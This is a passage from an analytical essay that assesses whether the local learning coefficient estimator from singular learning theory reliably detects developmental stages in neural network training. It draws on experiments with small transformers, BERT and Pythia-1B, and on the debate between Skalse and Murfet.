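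The LLC estimator only partly passes this kind of test. With fixed settings, repeated runs of the same network usually give similar curves. But in Cai's digit classifiers, changing only the baseline loss turned a rising curve into a falling one.

Agreement between instruments can also be weaker evidence than it seems. In the eighteenth century, the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured kiln heat by how much pieces of clay shrank, but his critics preferred several other methods. In a passage quoted in the NYU notes, Chang argues that these methods were as poorly established as Wedgwood's and that "their main strength was in their agreement with each other". The same caution applies to the agreement between SGLD and MALA on small networks.

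In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), the philosopher Ian Hacking argued that experiment can develop independently of theory, and that people can have good reasons to trust an instrument without a correct theory of how it works. Biologists trust microscopes partly because they can act on the things they see, and because microscopes that rely on different physical processes show the same structures. By this standard, the best evidence for the refined LLC is the ablation and path patching that confirmed the multigram circuit. That evidence would count in its favour even if singular learning theory turned out to be no help in understanding trained networks.

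### Does the theory justify the readings?

The theory applies at a minimum of a suitable loss, given enough data and a sampler that has converged. The curves used to identify stages of training come from checkpoints that are mostly not minima, in networks not trained by Bayesian updating. On the AXRP podcast, Murfet said that expecting stochastic gradient descent to go through the posterior's phase transitions is "not a theoretically justified step at this point". He added that even the posterior might not behave as expected from the leading terms, because nobody knows all the smaller ones.

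Dmitry Vaintrob, who had worked on the modular addition estimates, takes this point further in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. He accepts that the theory is exact for a fixed network as the number of examples goes to infinity, but objects that networks have so many parameters that the error at any realistic amount of data could be very large, perhaps exponential in the number of parameters. The theory also requires a degenerate direction to stay degenerate in the limit, so it treats a direction with even very slight curvature as an ordinary quadratic.

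Ji and colleagues found that in Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, SGLD chains run under standard settings moved weights by several times their typical size and changed the model's predictions. When the pull toward the starting weights was strong enough to prevent this, the samples reflected only the pull. The theory describes the geometry close to a solution, but at this scale the usual sampler apparently doesn't stay close to one.

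### What the researchers expected

Watanabe's theorems are proved, so experiments on transformers cannot refute them. But the estimates might confirm the hypothesis that networks trained by gradient descent behave somewhat like the Bayesian posterior. In judging whether they do, it matters what researchers expected before they had any results.

Timaeus's February 2024 update lists two main uncertainties from the start of the work. The first was whether anyone could estimate the theory's quantities at a useful scale, and whether its predictions held for realistic models. The second was whether structure in networks forms in phase transitions, how common these are, and whether researchers could detect them. Murfet told AXRP in 2024 that a year earlier he and his colleagues had been sceptical, because even in toy settings it wasn't clear that the predicted transitions occurred. The experiments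 could have contradicted the theory's predictions, which counts in favour of the results.

The transitions in the two transformers also differed from the original expectation. They were not necessarily fast in training steps, so the researchers began to call them "developmental stages". This was reasonable, since the theory sets no timescale for gradient descent. But it made the prediction less definite than a forecast of sudden jumps and easier to satisfy, because a stage of any length can fit almost any curve that occasionally flattens.

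A year later, in its review of 2024, Timaeus said it had verified basic predictions of the theory: that networks learn in stages, that the stages correspond to particular structures in the data, and that changes in local geometry reveal them. The first two are not specific to the theory. Murfet acknowledged on AXRP that people outside singular learning theory had independently proposed stagewise development. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a well-documented "distributional simplicity bias", by which networks learn simple statistics of their data before complicated ones. That bias is enough to predict a bigram stage early in a language model's training, without reference to λ. The third prediction is mainly about the instrument.

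The toy model of superposition provided a much sharper test. The theory predicted the number of examples at which the posterior would shift from five stored features to six, and sampling roughly confirmed that number, which few rival theories would produce. But the prediction used exact coefficients worked out by hand, and the test sampled the full posterior, so the confirmation did not depend on λ̂. It also concerned Bayesian learning, and gradient descent never made the same transition.

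### Would another measure have moved too?

Suppose an LLC boundary falls within 10% of the step at which a known circuit forms. The less likely this match would be by chance, the more strongly it supports the claim that the estimator responds to structure. By the rough calculation for the language model, randomly placed boundaries would produce such a match about one time in eight. If an estimator that responds to structure would produce one 80% of the time, the match multiplies the odds that this estimator responds to structure by more than six.

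The same match may be very weak evidence for the theory. A circuit makes the loss depend on weights that mattered less before, so almost any measure of how many weights matter might change when the circuit forms. If, hypothetically, the chance of a match is 80% when training resembles the posterior and 70% when it doesn't, a match raises the odds in favour of the theory by only about 14%. The match supports the theory less than it supports the instrument as long as other accounts of training also lead us to expect it.

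*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) supports the premise that other measures change as well. It reports on BERT, a model that learns by filling in missing words, trained from three seeds. The loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. At the start of the drop, some attention heads abruptly began to attend to grammatically related words, such as a noun and the adjective that modifies it. Later in the drop, the model's score on a test of English grammar started to climb.

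They also tracked intrinsic dimension, which estimates how many dimensions the model's representations occupy from the distances between neighbouring points. It declined for most of training but rose abruptly between those two events. The researchers attributed the rise to a phase of rapid memorization and related it to earlier work on information compression and critical learning periods. They did not need singular learning theory to detect or explain the change.

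Their causal evidence was also stronger than that in the LLC study of the two-layer language model. When they penalized attention to grammatical neighbours throughout training, the more complex grammatical abilities did not emerge. But nobody estimated λ̂ in these runs, so we can't say whether it would have changed direction at the same points. The loss also dropped sharply, which makes this an easy case for any instrument to detect.

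Defenders of the LLC can reply that it shows boundaries that other measures don't. In the regression transformer, the Hessian statistics showed only one of four boundaries, and many of the language model's stages are hard to see in its loss. Murfet said on AXRP that it "would feel like tea leaf reading" to tell a story about the small bumps in that loss curve without the other results.

This refutes the claim that any measure would do, but it gives the theory less support. The LLC differed most from simpler measures at the two boundaries in the regression transformer that the loss did not show. Its readings there also fitted the theory worst, because each boundary came at the end of a stage in which λ̂ fell, and the leading terms of the free energy formula don't allow that kind of transition.

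### A comparison with Fisher information

Ji and colleagues made the most direct attempt to find out what the LLC adds to ordinary curvature. They tested Pythia-1B on choosing the right closing bracket in nested strings of four bracket types. Using interventions alone, they identified a circuit of 26 attention heads and multilayer perceptrons. As a check, they removed the part of the signal that represents which brackets are still open. Accuracy on closing brackets fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, but stayed near 60% when they removed random parts of the same size.

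They then measured the geometry around each of the model's 144 components at 154 checkpoints. Because checkpoints may not be minima of the usual loss, they replaced it with the divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions, which is zero at the checkpoint and cannot be lower elsewhere. They also kept their samples in a region where the predictions hardly changed.

In that region, curvature accounted for nearly all of the estimate, and the part beyond the quadratic approximation was typically about 0.03% of the total. The estimate was effectively a count of constrained directions, those with high enough curvature. The researchers compared this count, and the simpler trace of the Fisher information matrix, with the effect of removing each component. The table gives the median correlation between changes in each measure and changes in that effect from one checkpoint to the next.

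| Measure | Circuit components | Other components |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Count of constrained directions | 0.09 | 0.47 |

The count is closer to the LLC than the trace is, yet it hardly followed the growth of the circuit. Ji and colleagues explain that once a circuit component has formed, it becomes more important by having a stronger effect along directions that are already constrained. This affects the trace but not the count. However, changes in the trace correlated almost as well with the typical removal effect across the whole model (0.50) as with the component's own (0.51), so the trace mostly follows a trend that all the components share.

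In a further, unexpected result, the ordinary SGLD estimate, whose chains leave the safe region, correlated at 0.46 with how well the model represented the distance to the last unclosed bracket. None of the local measures tracked how that representation developed. If this holds up, the ordinary estimator can detect something a network has learned, but by sampling weights too far away for the theory to apply.

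All this comes from one model and one artificial task, on which the model's final accuracy was only 59.5%. At the last checkpoint, a separate set of LLC estimates ranked the components in roughly the same order as the effects of removing them, with a correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, where the researchers had not identified a circuit, the correlation dropped to 0.16.

### Skalse's criticism and the replies

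In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), Joar Skalse disputed the more ambitious claim that the theory explains why neural networks generalize. A network with 500,000 parameters can fit 50,000 images of digits and still do well on new ones, but he argued that a polynomial with as many parameters would be expected to do badly. Explaining generalization requires identifying what makes the two differ. In Skalse's view, which functions a learner tends to learn depends on its prior and on how its parameters map to functions, and singular learning theory abstracts away from both.

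His example was a learner with 15 parameters that fits polynomials up to x⁴. The constant term is a single parameter, the coefficient of x is a product of two, and so on up to a product of five for x⁴. He argued that the learner would prefer a complicated polynomial to a simple one because the complicated one has a lower learning coefficient.

The rules for the volume law don't support this. A squared product contributes 1/2 to λ however many factors it has, so if the data determine all five coefficients, λ is 5/2 for every polynomial. Only the multiplicity differs, and it can reach 11 for a constant function and 7 for x⁴, which slightly favours the constant. With the single data point in Skalse's post, λ is 1/2 at every solution. His general point still holds, because the lookup-table model that Lau and colleagues built has the property he wanted.

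In the comments on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Murfet separated two puzzles. The first is how models with so many parameters can generalize at all, given how heavily the BIC penalizes them, and he thought the theory came close to resolving it. The second is why neural networks in particular generalize well on natural data. He agreed that the theory does not explain this, but he considered it real progress to reduce the question to why networks have low coefficients on such data. Skalse replied that Murfet had described his criticism better than he could himself.

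Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, disputed the charge that the theory ignores the map from parameters to functions. The coefficient λ depends on the data distribution, the prior and that map, so changing the map can change λ. This is true by definition, but the difficulty remains because the general theorems don't describe a neural network's map.

Another commenter tried to supply the missing step. If a network with three hidden units generated the data, then a network with four has a spare unit, which creates extra degeneracy. Simple data would then lead to a lower λ. Skalse answered that this assumes the networks' preferences match the world. His own explanation was that simple functions occupy far more of a network's parameter space than complex ones, and that gradient descent is roughly like picking at random among the parameters that fit the data. He thought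 low λ probably goes with simplicity in neural networks, but that anyone who assumes this no longer needs the rest of the theory.

Skalse also objected to the theory's reliance on infinite data and smooth losses. The two-weight network, whose perfect parameters form a cross, shows why smoothness matters. With the loss w₁²w₂² and a tolerance of 10⁻⁸, about 55% of the low-loss area in the square from −1 to 1 lies where both weights are below 0.1 in size. If the loss were instead the distance to the nearer axis, which is not smooth, the arms of the cross would have constant width and that share would be about 10%. How strongly the low-loss area concentrates around the most singular point therefore depends on the shape of the loss as well as the shape of the perfect set. Murfet answered that whether the large-data formulas apply is an empirical question, and that they had worked surprisingly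 well at small n in the toy model.

By the end, the two sides disagreed about less than the title suggests. Murfet accepted that some introductory writing had led readers to think the theory explained more than it does. For the time being, he saw its value in understanding phase transitions and emergent structure. Skalse had already written that it might help with phase shifts and could perhaps explain grokking well. Skalse's criticism therefore has little bearing on the stage-detection programme, but it removes one reason to believe the theory before seeing the evidence from stages.

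### Evidence after the fact

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, the 2026 review, describes the evidence for the LLC as "largely retrospective". Researchers find a transition in a finished run and then match it to something they already know. This objection overlaps with the worry about choosing measures to fit the boundaries, but it applies even when the measures are sound. Someone explaining a curve afterwards can leave out boundaries that matched nothing, such as the one at step 400 in the one-layer language model. If the curve had been used to forecast transitions, that boundary would have counted as a false alarm.

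The review raises the same concern about nearly all proposed early-warning signals. The usual progress measures for grokking, for example, require someone to analyse the completed mechanism and then look for traces of it at earlier checkpoints. The LLC has an advantage here because it needs no description of the mechanism. The review makes a similar point about refined LLCs, which can distinguish attention heads without anyone specifying beforehand what kinds to expect.

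Nobody has yet successfully forecast that a network still in training will soon change. Some of the later experiments involved prediction, but the search for the multigram circuit used a finished training run, and the reweighting experiments relied on a model that already contained the induction circuit.

### What the instrument sent back

Work on the estimator has also changed the theory, starting with the definition of λ. Watanabe's coefficient describes the global minima of the loss, and Lau and colleagues extended it to local minima. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* notes that this made the theory more practical, because people rarely have access to global minima. Refined LLCs and the version for reinforcement learning adapted the definition again to suit particular experiments. Wang and Murfet later reversed the calculation to go from a desired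 change in the network to a change in the data, though they still take the posterior and the free energy from the original theory.

Practical use has also increased the demand for exact values. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives bounds at singular points, where an earlier formula did not directly apply. That formula had sometimes given results far from the known coefficients. Such bounds could expose an estimate that is too high, but they can't reveal the underestimates that short chains produce. The paper mentions the use of learning coefficients to study training, but mathematicians had been calculating them for particular models long before 2023, so the estimator only partly explains this work.

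Ji and colleagues added a result that connects the theory to interventions. A component's LLC is exactly half the number of independent ways in which small changes to its weights alter the model's predictions on a set of inputs, provided that number stays constant near the checkpoint. This gives mechanistic researchers a concrete meaning for the coefficient, though only where nothing more singular than a quadratic occurs.

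The anomalies have so far produced less theory. Nobody has derived the long fall of λ̂ in the regression transformer from the free energy formula, or explained why so few draws give consistent estimates in large models. The stability of the estimates away from minima led Chen and Murfet to their account of effective distributions, which is probably the closest to a theoretical response. Physicists eventually used theory to correct their thermometers, but theorists cannot yet do the same for λ̂ because they have not worked out what it should be at a checkpoint in the middle of training.
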